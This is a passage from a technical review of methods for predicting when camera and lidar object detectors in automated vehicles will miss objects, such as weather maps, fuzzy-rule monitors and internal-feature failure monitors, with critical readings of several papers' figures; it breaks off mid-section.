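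### Warnings from fuzzy rules

A vehicle may not need a score if it gets a reliable warning. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a detector has missed something and gives the reasons in a form people can read. The study used the detector YOLOv5x6 and 8,753 dashcam images from BDD100K, about 70% of them for training. The monitor's eight inputs were labels for weather, scene type and time of day; measurements of brightness, clearness and contrast; and yes/no flags for blur and low contrast.

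During training, the monitor sorts images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a prototype, a typical example such as "clear, city street, daytime, contrast 0.67", and a rule that maps conditions like these to a prediction. The groups are fuzzy, so an image can belong to several of them to different degrees. Its membership in a group is

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is its distance from the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. An image at the prototype has a membership of 1, and an image one spread away has 0.5. The monitor learns from one image at a time, so engineers can update it after they retrain the detector.

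Training produced ten groups, two of which predicted misses. The prototype of one was a very dark city street on a clear night, and that of the other was a city street on an overcast day. Salvi and colleagues excluded these conditions from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the validation images, and tested the monitor on the rest. They used three measures, each a share of all tested images:

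- safety gain: the detector missed something and the monitor gave a warning
- residual hazard: the detector missed something and the monitor gave no warning
- availability cost: the detector missed nothing but the monitor gave a warning anyway

They compared the monitor with three other classifiers and with random warnings. The last two columns of the table follow from the first three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images with a miss flagged | Good images flagged |
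|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 2% |

The fuzzy monitor gave few false alarms because it gave few alarms overall. It flagged only 4% of the images in which the detector had missed something. Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did, but it had the smallest safety gain of the five they compared. They argue that there was little to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. That is hard to accept, since the detector still missed something in about 41% of the remaining images.

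The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain plus residual hazard should equal the share of images with a miss, which is the same for every monitor, but the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47. Random warnings should flag the same share of good and bad images, but the table implies that they flagged 39% of good images and 51% of bad ones. The decision tree seems to have a similar gap of about 12 points, so its result is not evidence that it learned anything.

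A second test counted only misses that could make the vehicle hit a stopped car ahead. About 11 images contained such a miss. The fuzzy monitor flagged none of them, while random warnings flagged about 40%. The neural network flagged about 85% of them, but also 77% of all other images.

The results may be poor partly because none of the eight inputs is a count of the objects in view, and weather labels are little help in judging how busy a street is. Becker and colleagues counted about 12 vehicles per daytime city image in BDD100K. The more objects an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one, even if nothing else changes, as in the nuScenes frames.

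### Averages over many images

Conditions seem more useful for predicting the average for a group of images. Becker and colleagues sorted BDD100K images into six groups by road type (city street, highway or residential) and time of day (day or night). They ran a small YOLOv10 detector, trained on everyday photographs, and measured how its detection rate, precision and false alarms per image changed with the score threshold in each group. They then trained a model to predict a group's curves from the brightness statistics of a single image. They meant this model only as a baseline for their own method, which uses the detector's internal features, but it is a good test of how well one simple condition predicts performance.

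| Prediction | Error for vehicles | Error for people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training groups | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Brightness of one image | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Curves of the correct training group | 0.007 | 0.012 |

The error is the average gap between the predicted and measured curves, so 0.037 is slightly less than 4 percentage points. Using brightness reduced the error by almost half for vehicles and by about 30% for people. The last row is a reference that a car could not use, because it requires knowing the correct group.

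For vehicles, predictions from brightness were more accurate than the plain average on city streets, on residential roads by day and on highways at night. The average was more accurate on highways by day (error 0.024 against 0.057) and on residential roads at night (0.029 against 0.048), presumably because different kinds of road can look equally bright. The average was also more accurate for people on city streets at night, but only because it happened to lie close to the correct curve. All the images came from one dataset, so the results do not show whether the model would work with another camera or in another country.

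Physics offers another way to predict average performance. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) predicts the greatest distance at which a radar or lidar sensor can detect a pedestrian in a given amount of rain or fog. The researchers placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 m in an indoor test hall, and produced rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour and fog with a visibility of 20 and 6 m. They counted the dummy as detected if the radar registered an average of at least one point on it, or the lidar an average of at least ten. They used no neural network to recognise the pedestrian.

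Their model starts from standard formulas. The returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, and rain and fog weaken it further at a rate that depends on their density. The maximum detection distance is where the signal drops to the weakest level the sensor can register. The formulas leave out effects such as drops on the sensor, so the researchers multiplied the rain and fog terms by factors fitted to their measurements and used the untuned formulas as the baseline.

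For lidar in rain, the untuned formulas were already close. For lidar in fog, the fitted factor was 0.199, so the original formula had overstated the fog's effect about fivefold. For radar, most of the improvement came from a better description of the sensor, unrelated to weather. After that correction, the rain and fog terms needed no tuning.

Weihmayr and colleagues report that the tuned model is more accurate, but they show this only in plots and give no numerical error. They also compared it with the measurements they had used to tune it, so a closer fit was expected.

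To convert a detection distance into a detection rate, you need to know how far away the pedestrians are. Suppose fog shortens a lidar's range to 10 m. If pedestrians are spread evenly over the first 40 m, the lidar will detect about 25% of them, but if most are waiting at a crossing 8 m ahead, it will detect most of them.

### Which conditions matter most

For camera detectors, distance and occlusion are the best predictors of detection rate, followed by darkness. Dense fog also matters, but a label of just "fog", "rain" or "snow" is a weak predictor.

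The best evidence on distance and occlusion comes from Kuznietsov and colleagues, whose random forest predicted whether a detector would find each annotated pedestrian in 150 nuScenes scenes. This target is closer to a detection rate than most others. They tested six detectors, each at the score threshold that gave the best F1. The three camera detectors found 52% to 57% of the pedestrians, and the three lidar detectors found 63% to 85%.

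Shapley values show which inputs the forest relied on. An input's Shapley value is how much a prediction changes when that input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. For the camera detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion had the largest values. Two of the lidar detectors depended more on occlusion, walking speed and posture. Lidar detectors in general were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving.

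Kuznietsov and colleagues do not report the forest's accuracy or any baseline. Shapley values explain the forest's predictions, so if those were poor, the values may be weak evidence about the detectors. Two simpler statistics that do not involve the forest support the findings for cameras. The results differed for the lidar detector PointPillars, where posture, speed and occlusion mattered in the simpler statistics, but the forest relied mostly on the length of the pedestrian's box, distance and location.

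Weather had little influence, but the data contained little bad weather. Visibility was never below 6.3 km, rainfall never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, and the temperature never fell below 21.7 °C. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* had earlier used the same combination of a forest and Shapley values, and the rain label in nuScenes hardly mattered there either. The weather readings also stayed the same throughout each 20-second scene, so when the forest gave some weight to wind direction and dew point for PointPillars, those readings may only have served to identify particular scenes.

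Simulation can supply the missing bad-weather data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of occlusion, which gave 972 scenarios, and later added more extreme ones. It ran five detectors and averaged their scores for the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. This average measures sensitivity to conditions. It isn't a prediction, and it isn't a detection rate either, since an average of 0.75 could mean that all five detectors scored the sign 0.75, or that four scored it 0.94 and one missed it.

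Among the weather settings, fog and sun height had the largest effects. The lowest sun setting was 10° below the horizon, so "low sun" here includes night. Occlusion delayed detection, and scores were lower at greater distances.

Weather alone can be a poor predictor of the score in individual scenarios. At 25.55 m, the distance the car needed to stop, the average score was practically zero in a scenario with clear weather, where a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. It was about 0.70 in a scenario with full cloud, maximum rain, moderate fog and a low sun, where a tree partly hid the sign. A model that used only the weather would have ranked these two scenarios in the wrong order.

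Real fog did much less harm to the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues had trained on clear daytime images.

| Condition | Drop in mAP across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Night | 50–63% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Fog | 0–3% |

These drops are in mAP averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, which hides an important loss in the detection of people. All five detectors found a smaller share of the people in fog. YOLO11m's detection rate for people fell from 0.55 to 0.45, while its rate for cars stayed at 0.76. The size of the drop is uncertain because the foggy images contained only 238 people. The fog may also have been thinner than in the simulation, since neither dataset's labels include visibility distance.

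The losses in rain and snow may partly reflect the change of dataset noted earlier. Becker and colleagues compared weather conditions within one dataset, BDD100K. They found that daytime rain and snow changed the detector's curves for vehicles by 0.50 and 0.42 on their distance scale, while two samples taken in the same weather could differ by up to 0.44. Darkness had a clear effect in both studies, and in theirs it changed the curves by 1.77 to 2.36. They had too few foggy images to draw a conclusion about fog.

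### How much conditions can explain in one frame

The two most informative conditions, distance and occlusion, are unknown for any object the detector has missed. What remains can have a large effect on the average and still explain little about a single pedestrian. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m found 54% of people by day and 32% at night. Suppose half of all pedestrians appear by day and half at night, so that the overall detection rate is 43%. If a found pedestrian counts as 1 and a missed one as 0, then

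- total variance: 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.245
- variance explained by time of day: (0.54 − 0.32)² / 4 = 0.012

Time of day therefore explains only about 5% of the variance. If the misses are independent, it would explain about a third of the variance in the detection rate across frames with ten pedestrians each, and nearly all of it across groups of a thousand. Results are better for groups than for single images largely because averaging removes the chance scatter discussed earlier, so the better results don't mean that the group models are better.

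Distance could explain far more. If a detector found 95% of nearby pedestrians and 35% of distant ones, and the two were equally common, distance would explain about 40% of the variance in whether a given pedestrian is detected. Venkataramanan and colleagues point to the same problem in their own data, where the true scores depended heavily on the objects' locations.

A scene label can partly stand in for object size. In the BDD100K training images that Becker and colleagues used, 82% of vehicles on daytime highways were less than 32 pixels tall at the detector's input, compared with 70% on city streets. They note that some of the difference between scenes therefore comes from their contents, not image quality. A model that learns to predict a lower detection rate on highways may be right when the road is open and most vehicles are far away, but wrong in a traffic jam, when many are close.

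## Can performance be predicted for weather or places not yet tested?

Researchers can predict a detector's performance in an untested mix of weather very accurately if the weather is simulated and the road scenes stay the same. Predictions are less accurate for a new view of a known road. When researchers left a whole stretch of road out of the data, a simple prediction from similar-looking frames was no better than an average. It is still unclear whether these results hold for real weather on a new route.

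### Mapping a detector's limits in simulated weather

Li and colleagues' method, ALONSO, maps the weather in which a particular detector reaches a required F1, which they set at 0.65. They took 7,481 annotated road images from KITTI and used software to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. The vehicles and their annotations stay the same, so any change in F1 comes from the edit.

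To add fog, the software first estimates how far away each part of the scene is. The share of light from an object that reaches the camera is then

transmission = exp(−0.06 · s · d)

where s is the fog level and d is the distance in metres. For a car 40 m away at fog level 0.5, this gives exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30, so the camera receives 30% of the car's light. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the same law and define visibility as the distance at which transmission drops to 5%. On the ALONSO scale, that distance is about 50/s metres. Level 1 therefore means a visibility of 50 m, and the lightest fog, level 1/8, means 400 m. Fog officially begins at a visibility of 1 km, so the map has no level for thin fog.

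To test one weather setting, Li and colleagues edit all the images, run the detector with a score threshold of 0.25, and compute F1 from the pooled counts. Combining three kinds of weather at nine levels each gives 729 settings, so testing them all would take about 5.5 million edited images per detector.

Because the target is F1, the detector can still miss many objects in a setting that passes. With a precision of 0.90, an F1 of 0.65 means a detection rate of only 0.51. The measure covers only cars, vans and trucks, so the maps don't show how well the detector finds pedestrians.

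### Choosing the next test

ALONSO avoids most of the tests by fitting a Gaussian process, the smooth model described earlier, to the settings measured so far. For each untested setting, the model gives an estimated F1, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The chance that the detector meets the requirement there is

p = Φ((μ − 0.65) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product p(1 − p) measures how uncertain this verdict is. It is 0.25 when the chances are even and close to 0 when the verdict is nearly certain. Adding it up over all untested settings gives the total uncertainty, U. The next setting to test is the one expected to reduce U the most:

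x* = arg max over x of [ U − E(U after testing x) ]

To save computing time, the software compares at most 16 candidates. Eight are the settings closest to the requirement relative to their uncertainty, and eight are those with the largest σ.

In one run with fog and darkness, the eighth test used the setting described earlier, where YOLO11s had a 54% chance of passing. Testing it would remove its own uncertainty of 0.25 and was expected to remove another 1.28 from other settings, because F1 tends to be similar in similar weather. For the fifteenth test, the runner-up was more uncertain than the chosen setting (0.19 against 0.15), but testing it was expected to remove less uncertainty from the others (0.18 against 0.26).

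After each test, the software counts the untested settings that are still in doubt, meaning those whose 90% interval for F1 includes 0.65. It stops testing when this count is at most 10% of the grid three times in a row.

With three kinds of weather, testing stopped after an average of 69 of the 729 settings, counting only grids that contained both passing and failing settings. In 188 of 190 runs, the finished map misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. The other two runs each missed one failing setting, out of six in one run and thirteen in the other. A small pocket of failure is easy to miss when most of the grid passes. Choosing settings at random took more tests, 112 on average, and met the same accuracy target in only 44 runs.

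Li and colleagues also checked settings between the grid points. With a fixed number of tests (64 for three kinds of weather), ALONSO was wrong in 0.25% of these predictions, compared with 1.45% when tests were chosen at random. HiddenGems, an earlier method that also concentrates on the boundary between passing and failing, was wrong in 0.29%, so the exact rule for selecting tests matters less than the general strategy of testing near the boundary. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) applied this strategy earlier, using Gaussian processes to find where an automated vehicle reaches its limits when approaching a traffic jam.

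The number of tests saved also depends on how many kinds of weather vary at once. When only one varied, the full grid required just 1.2 times as many tests as ALONSO used.

### Each detector needs its own map

Li and colleagues mapped three detectors on the same images. RT-DETR-L is a transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks. The last column counts all 4,201 weather settings in the study.

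| Detector | F1 in clear weather | F1 at fog 0.5, darkness 1 | Settings with F1 of at least 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s performed best of the three in clear weather but was the only one to fail at the fog-and-darkness setting. Such reversals were rare. Faster R-CNN passed where YOLO11s failed at only 28 settings, and the opposite happened at 769. Clear-weather F1 was therefore a good basis for choosing between these two detectors, but it poorly predicted the conditions in which either would fail.

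Using one detector's map to predict another's results raised the error from 0.95% to 34.50%. Much of this increase came from differences in the detectors' overall performance. When Li and colleagues fitted one shared map and shifted it up or down for each detector, the error was 12.32% with the same total number of tests and 5.22% with three times as many. An old detector's map might therefore be a useful starting point for testing its successor, but the successor still needs its own tests.

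The size of the penalty also depends on the requirement. RT-DETR-L exceeded the 0.65 requirement by only 0.05 in clear weather, so a small loss was enough to make it fail. A lower requirement would probably have made the three maps look more alike.

### Predicting for a new frame

The maps so far combine results from thousands of images. Li and colleagues also tried to predict the map for a single new frame from its clear image, using measured maps from other frames of the same drive. They tested this on 6,676 frames from 40 drives.

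The method correctly judged 77.76% of weather settings for a new frame without any test on that frame, compared with 66.00% for the average of the drive. Most of the gain came from finding similar frames, since using their measured maps without the neural network gave 77.47%.

Accuracy rose to 81.95% after four tests on the new frame, one in clear conditions and three in different weather mixes. The method wrongly passed 16% of the settings where the detector failed, down from 22%. A vehicle could not run these four tests on the road, because computing F1 requires annotations of the vehicles in the new frame.

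The new frames were scattered through each drive, so most had close neighbours among the measured ones. In a harder test, Li and colleagues held out a whole stretch of the drive and predicted the map for each frame in it by copying the map of the most similar remaining frame.

| Prediction | Error, scattered frames | Error, whole stretch held out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar frame | 24.1% | 38.7% |
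| Copy a random frame from the drive | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Use the average of the drive | 34.0% | 37.8% |

Once the close neighbours were removed, copying the most similar frame was slightly worse than using the average. The full method might do better than copying, but it was not included in this test. The frames also all came from the same drive, so prediction would probably be even harder in a different city.

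### Learning from earlier drives

Gurău and colleagues used real conditions instead of edited images. They drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times, about 60 km in total, and measured a pedestrian detector's success rate at each place, counting both misses and false alarms as failures. They used these rates to decide, frame by frame, whether the car should offer to drive itself or leave the driving to a human.

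The beta distribution described earlier gives the likely values of the success rate θ at a place. The detector counts as failing there if θ is at or below a chosen level τ. Offering autonomy is the better choice when

C_offer · P(θ ≤ τ) < C_deny · P(θ > τ)

where C_offer is the cost of driving autonomously while the detector is failing, and C_deny is the cost of handing over to a human unnecessarily. In the earlier example of 8 successes in 10 events, the chance that θ is at most 0.7 is 0.31. With equal costs, the car offers autonomy, because 0.31 is less than 0.69. If a wrong offer costs three times as much as a wrong denial, the left side becomes 0.94 and the car does not offer.

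Gurău and colleagues chose the past records by location alone or by both location and similar appearance. The table shows results for an older detector (SVM+ACF) and a neural network (MS-CNN), with τ = 0.6 and equal costs. A frame counts as an error if it has at least one miss or false alarm. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates of wrong decisions.

| Detector | Records chosen by | Share of route with autonomy offered | Errors in those frames | Errors in all frames |
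|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM+ACF | location | 7% | 21% | 43% |
| SVM+ACF | location and appearance | 41% | 30% | 43% |
| MS-CNN | location | 17% | 41% | 51% |
| MS-CNN | location and appearance | 33% | 43% | 51% |

The records contain useful information, because errors were less common in frames where the car offered autonomy. But even in the best case, about one in five of those frames had an error. Some of the errors may be faults in the lidar labels.

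At τ = 0.6 with the older detector, the location method made the wrong decision in 53% of frames, mostly by denying autonomy where the detector was working well. Adding appearance lowered the error rate to 40%, while always offering autonomy would have been wrong in 43% of frames. The location method's result contradicts Gurău and colleagues' conclusion that both methods make fewer wrong decisions than always or never offering autonomy.

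The decisions also changed too often to be practical. With MS-CNN and τ = 0.7, the car switched between offering and denying autonomy about once every metre. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can take up to 15 seconds to regain control, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 m. A usable system would have to combine the predictions over much longer stretches of road.

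The location method needs no camera image, so an operator can use it before a trip starts. However, it has no information about streets the car has never visited, so its estimate there stays at the starting value of 0.5.

### The intensity at which detection first fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, calculate an average first-failure intensity for each kind of weather. For fog, they edit a clear image, increasing the fog in steps of 2.5% of the software's maximum until the detector's output no longer matches its output on the original. They record the intensity at that point and average it over 100 images.

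| Detector | Fog: mean (standard deviation) | Rain: mean (standard deviation) | Snow: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.37 (0.18) |
| YOLO11s | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.15 (0.18) |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.19 (0.23) |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.21) | 0.13 (0.20) |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN could be dangerous above 70% fog. That limit is too high, because 70% is the average fog level at which the detector failed, and it failed on many images at lower levels. If the failure levels are normally distributed, the detector would already have failed on 5% of images at about 40% fog. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe limit may have to account for this spread.

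The measure is also very different from a detection rate, because it tracks only the object that the detector recognised best in each image. A detector could stop detecting a distant cyclist in light fog, and this would not count as a failure as long as it still found the car in front.

First-failure intensity can also rank detectors differently from a fixed requirement. Faster R-CNN first failed at 72% intensity and YOLO11s at 44%, averaged over seven weather and lighting conditions, but YOLO11s met the F1 requirement in more settings than Faster R-CNN in the ALONSO study. The images, edits and standards all differed. First-failure intensity compares each detector with its own clear-weather output, while the F1 requirement is the same for all detectors.

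Mahin and colleagues found a similar split in real weather: the detector that loses the smallest share of its mAP does not always end up with the highest. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather mAP on average and YOLO11m kept 75%, but YOLO11m still had the higher mAP in bad weather, at 0.51 against 0.45.

Retraining a detector also changes the weather intensity at which it fails. Pettersen and Zhu tested a YOLOv5s model that finds cones for a racing car, before and after training it on simulated weather. With sun flare, the average intensity at which the model first failed rose from 65% to 92.5%. With snow, it fell from 72.4% to 69.7% or less, depending on the version.

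### Smooth averages and erratic frames

ALONSO works because F1 changes gradually with the weather when averaged over thousands of vehicles, but this is often not true for a single frame. In one KITTI drive, Li and colleagues applied light fog and slight darkness (both at level 0.25) to three consecutive frames, each with four vehicles to find. YOLO11s found two, then one, then two, with no false alarms. The detection rate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40, then both returned to their earlier values. F1 crossed the requirement twice although the weather had not changed.

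Between consecutive frames, the verdict on whether the detector met the requirement changed 11% of the time in clear conditions and 17% in fog at level 0.5. Each frame contains so few vehicles that one extra miss can change the verdict.

Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one. If it does not, reporting only the first intensity at which it fails could leave out a higher range where it works again.

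Some irregularities come from the editing software. In the same study, the confidence of all four detectors dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60% rain. In snow it dropped between 0% and 2.5% intensity, then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the edits because all the detectors changed at the same points. The recovery in snow also suggests this, since real snow is unlikely to get easier to see through as it gets heavier.

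### Simulated and real weather

To use a weather map on the road, an operator has to convert real weather to the map's scale. For fog on the ALONSO scale, the visibility formula does this, so a visibility of 200 m corresponds to level 50/200 = 0.25. Pettersen and Zhu have no such conversion for their intensities, which they say must first be matched to measured visibility and rainfall. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, has calibrated fog densities but still advises checking results against real measurements before applying them to real fog.

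Rain is hard to calibrate even in test facilities that spray real water. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a German facility whose rain system was set to 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour but produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. It also describes a lidar test in which the number of laser points on a target fell as rain increased, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm per hour. The researchers who ran that test attributed the recovery to a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops. Anyone who fitted a performance curve to the nominal settings would have mistaken a change in the equipment for an effect of heavier rain.

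Even when simulated weather has the right intensity, the detector may respond to it differently than to real weather. The broadest comparison concerns segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many such models on artificially degraded street images and on real bad-weather images from the ACDC dataset. Across models, average performance on the artificial and real images had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone but only 0.35 for fog.

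These correlations show whether models that do well in simulated weather also do well in real weather. They don't show whether performance falls by the same amount in both, so even the snow result would not justify a limit such as "safe up to level 0.5". The fog result may also be too pessimistic for ALONSO, because the simulated fog in that comparison ignores distance, while the ALONSO fog accounts for it.

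Mohamed and Huang used simulated fog that does depend on distance, but for training detectors rather than testing them. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear images or on the same images with simulated fog, then tested it on 1,140 images of real fog from another dataset. The detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 0.065, and the two trained on foggy images had 0.063 and 0.059. If simulated fog presented the same difficulties as real fog, training on it should have helped. But all three scores are so low that the change of dataset may have mattered more than the fog.

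Fog that looks more realistic also doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's images to those from an older method in 93% of comparisons. But when the researchers pre-trained detectors on fog from each method and then trained them further on real fog, they found no significant difference in performance.

A direct test would be to predict a detector's performance on a road from clear images edited to simulate bad weather, then measure it on the same road in real bad weather. *CATS-V2V* (2025) provides suitable data, with annotated drives at ten locations under ten combinations of weather, lighting and traffic. The vehicles can differ between visits, so the comparison would have to use averages over many frames and allow for differences in traffic.

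## Can the detector's own boxes and internal features predict what it misses?

A small network that uses a detector's internal features can identify many of the frames where the detector does badly. In the few tests that compared the two, internal features worked better than general image features. Their advantage over simpler signals from the detector is less certain, because a monitor trained on confidence scores sometimes came close, and in one case a plain count of boxes would have done better. All these monitors learn from annotated images, and none predicts a detection rate.

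### A warning for each frame

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a monitor to recognise frames in which Faster R-CNN performs badly. They calculated mAP for each annotated frame and labelled the frame a failure if its mAP was below a chosen limit. Missed objects and false detections both lower mAP, so a warning from the monitor does not distinguish between them.

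The monitor reads the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. For each channel in that layer, it takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the image. One of the two backbones in the study, ResNet50, has 2,048 channels there, which gives 6,144 numbers per frame. A small network turns these numbers into a probability of failure.

The detector looked for people and cars in KITTI and BDD100K. The table gives the AUROC of the monitor and some alternatives with the smaller backbone, ResNet18. Two of the alternatives use only the image, with features from networks that other researchers had trained to classify objects or places.

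| Warning signal | KITTI | BDD100K | Trained on BDD100K, tested on KITTI | Trained on KITTI, tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes scored above 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.465 |
| Low mean score of those boxes | 0.320 | 0.653 | 0.507 | 0.623 |
| Object-classifier features | 0.851 | 0.744 | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| Place-classifier features | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.624 | 0.837 |
| Pooled internal features | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.856 |

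The number of boxes is more informative than its reported AUROC suggests. Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to be difficult, so they treated a high count as the warning. If a low count is the warning instead, the AUROC on KITTI becomes 1 − 0.128 = 0.872, close to the 0.902 of the internal features. With ResNet50 it would be 0.890, higher than the 0.855 of the best version of the internal features. The monitor may therefore have learned little more on KITTI than how many boxes the detector reports. It learned much more on BDD100K, where the reversed count would reach only 0.632.

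Whether crowded frames look dangerous depends on how researchers define failure. In the nuScenes test, crowded frames were the dangerous ones, but a miss lowers per-frame mAP more when the frame has fewer objects. If a detector misses the only object in a frame, mAP drops to zero, but if it misses one of ten, mAP drops by only about a tenth.

The KITTI figures may also be too high. Rahman and colleagues split the images at random, and KITTI contains many images from the same drives. For BDD100K they used one frame per video, which avoids this problem.

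They also report that 52% to 66% of failures triggered a warning when the test images came from the training dataset, and 79% to 82% when the images came from the other dataset. They conclude that the monitor is more useful on unfamiliar data. But they give no false-alarm rate at these settings, and a monitor that simply raised more alarms on unfamiliar images would show the same increase.

### From single frames to windows

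In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), the same researchers switched from single frames to windows of ten frames. They cite evidence that slightly shifting or resizing an image can change a neural network's output a lot. The mAP of two neighbouring frames can therefore differ sharply even when nothing important has changed on the road, and a monitor that judged each frame separately would raise needless alarms.

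Using a window of frames also reduces the noise from small vehicle counts, which made results from single KITTI frames erratic. With four vehicles in each frame, one extra miss lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points in a single frame but by only 2.5 points over ten. Rahman and colleagues tried several window lengths and chose ten frames because shorter windows fluctuated too much and longer ones smoothed away real changes.

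Using a window makes the response slower. At ten frames a second, a window covers one second, so missing a pedestrian in the last two frames barely affects the result. A window is therefore better for judging whether the detector is performing well on a street than for telling whether it has just missed someone.

The new monitor reads every convolutional layer of the backbone instead of only the last. It sorts each window into one of five mAP ranges, each 0.2 wide, and a window with an mAP below 0.4 counts as a failure. The researchers trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on another, then tested both on a third, which is a much harder test than a random split of one dataset.

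With Faster R-CNN, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 for the four combinations of datasets. A monitor that pooled only the last layer reached 0.56 to 0.64, and one trained on the scores, sizes and overlaps of the reported boxes reached 0.53 to 0.65.

Some of these figures cannot be right. For RetinaNet tested on KITTI, the paper reports that the monitor catches 95.3% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but that it needs a false-alarm rate of 10.9% to catch 95%. The results for box scores and sizes are also identical for both detectors, except that two dataset combinations are swapped. This is probably a copying error, because the two detectors output different boxes. The all-layer monitor may well be better, but it is unclear by how much.

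Rahman and colleagues also removed all objects less than 25 pixels wide or high, which excludes many distant pedestrians and vehicles.

### Choosing the layers

Early layers of a network respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger patterns such as wheels or whole cars. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reports that the best layer varies by dataset and that no guidelines exist for choosing one. *LFA* addresses this with Layer Feature Attention, a monitor that learns how much weight to give each layer.

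It averages every channel in each of the four stages of a ResNet50 backbone, which gives lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. It converts these to lists of equal length, and a small transformer combines them to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. The table compares its AUROC with that of a monitor trained on confidence scores and one trained on the last stage alone.

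| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

This comparison with scores is fairer than the nuScenes one, which used the maximum score without training and found it worse than chance, because here both monitors were trained on the same labels. On BDD100K, the monitor using scores came within 0.007 and 0.015 of the one using internal features. The paper gives no error margins, so differences this small may not be real. On KITTI, the internal features have a clearer lead. Much of the apparent failure of confidence scores may therefore come from using a single score without training.

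Results at a fixed alarm threshold are less consistent. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the four-stage monitor failed to flag only 3% of the frames where the detector missed an object, but 31% of its alarms were false, as calculated from its F1 score. On KITTI with DETR, it failed to flag 21% of such frames, compared with 6% when the monitor used only the last stage.

The reported numbers imply that DETR missed objects in at least 60% or so of the KITTI frames, although *LFA* explains the KITTI result by saying that DETR made few errors there. About 96% of the last-stage monitor's alarms were correct, which fits its AUROC of 0.891 only if misses were that common. A high F1 is easy to get when failures are so frequent. If 60% of frames contained a miss, a monitor that flagged every frame would score 0.75.

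The learned weights differed between datasets. With Faster R-CNN, the second stage received the most weight on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67). Giving all four stages equal weight on KITTI still produced an AUROC of 0.820, so more than half of the improvement over using the last stage alone came simply from using more layers.

### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

Zimmermann and colleagues add a second opinion in their method, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction. They run an image through YOLOv8 and also through DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. One network converts YOLOv8's internal features into a list of 64 numbers, a, and another does the same for DINO's features, b. In between, YOLOv8's features pass through layers that can also draw on DINO's. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

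safety score = a · b / (|a| |b|)

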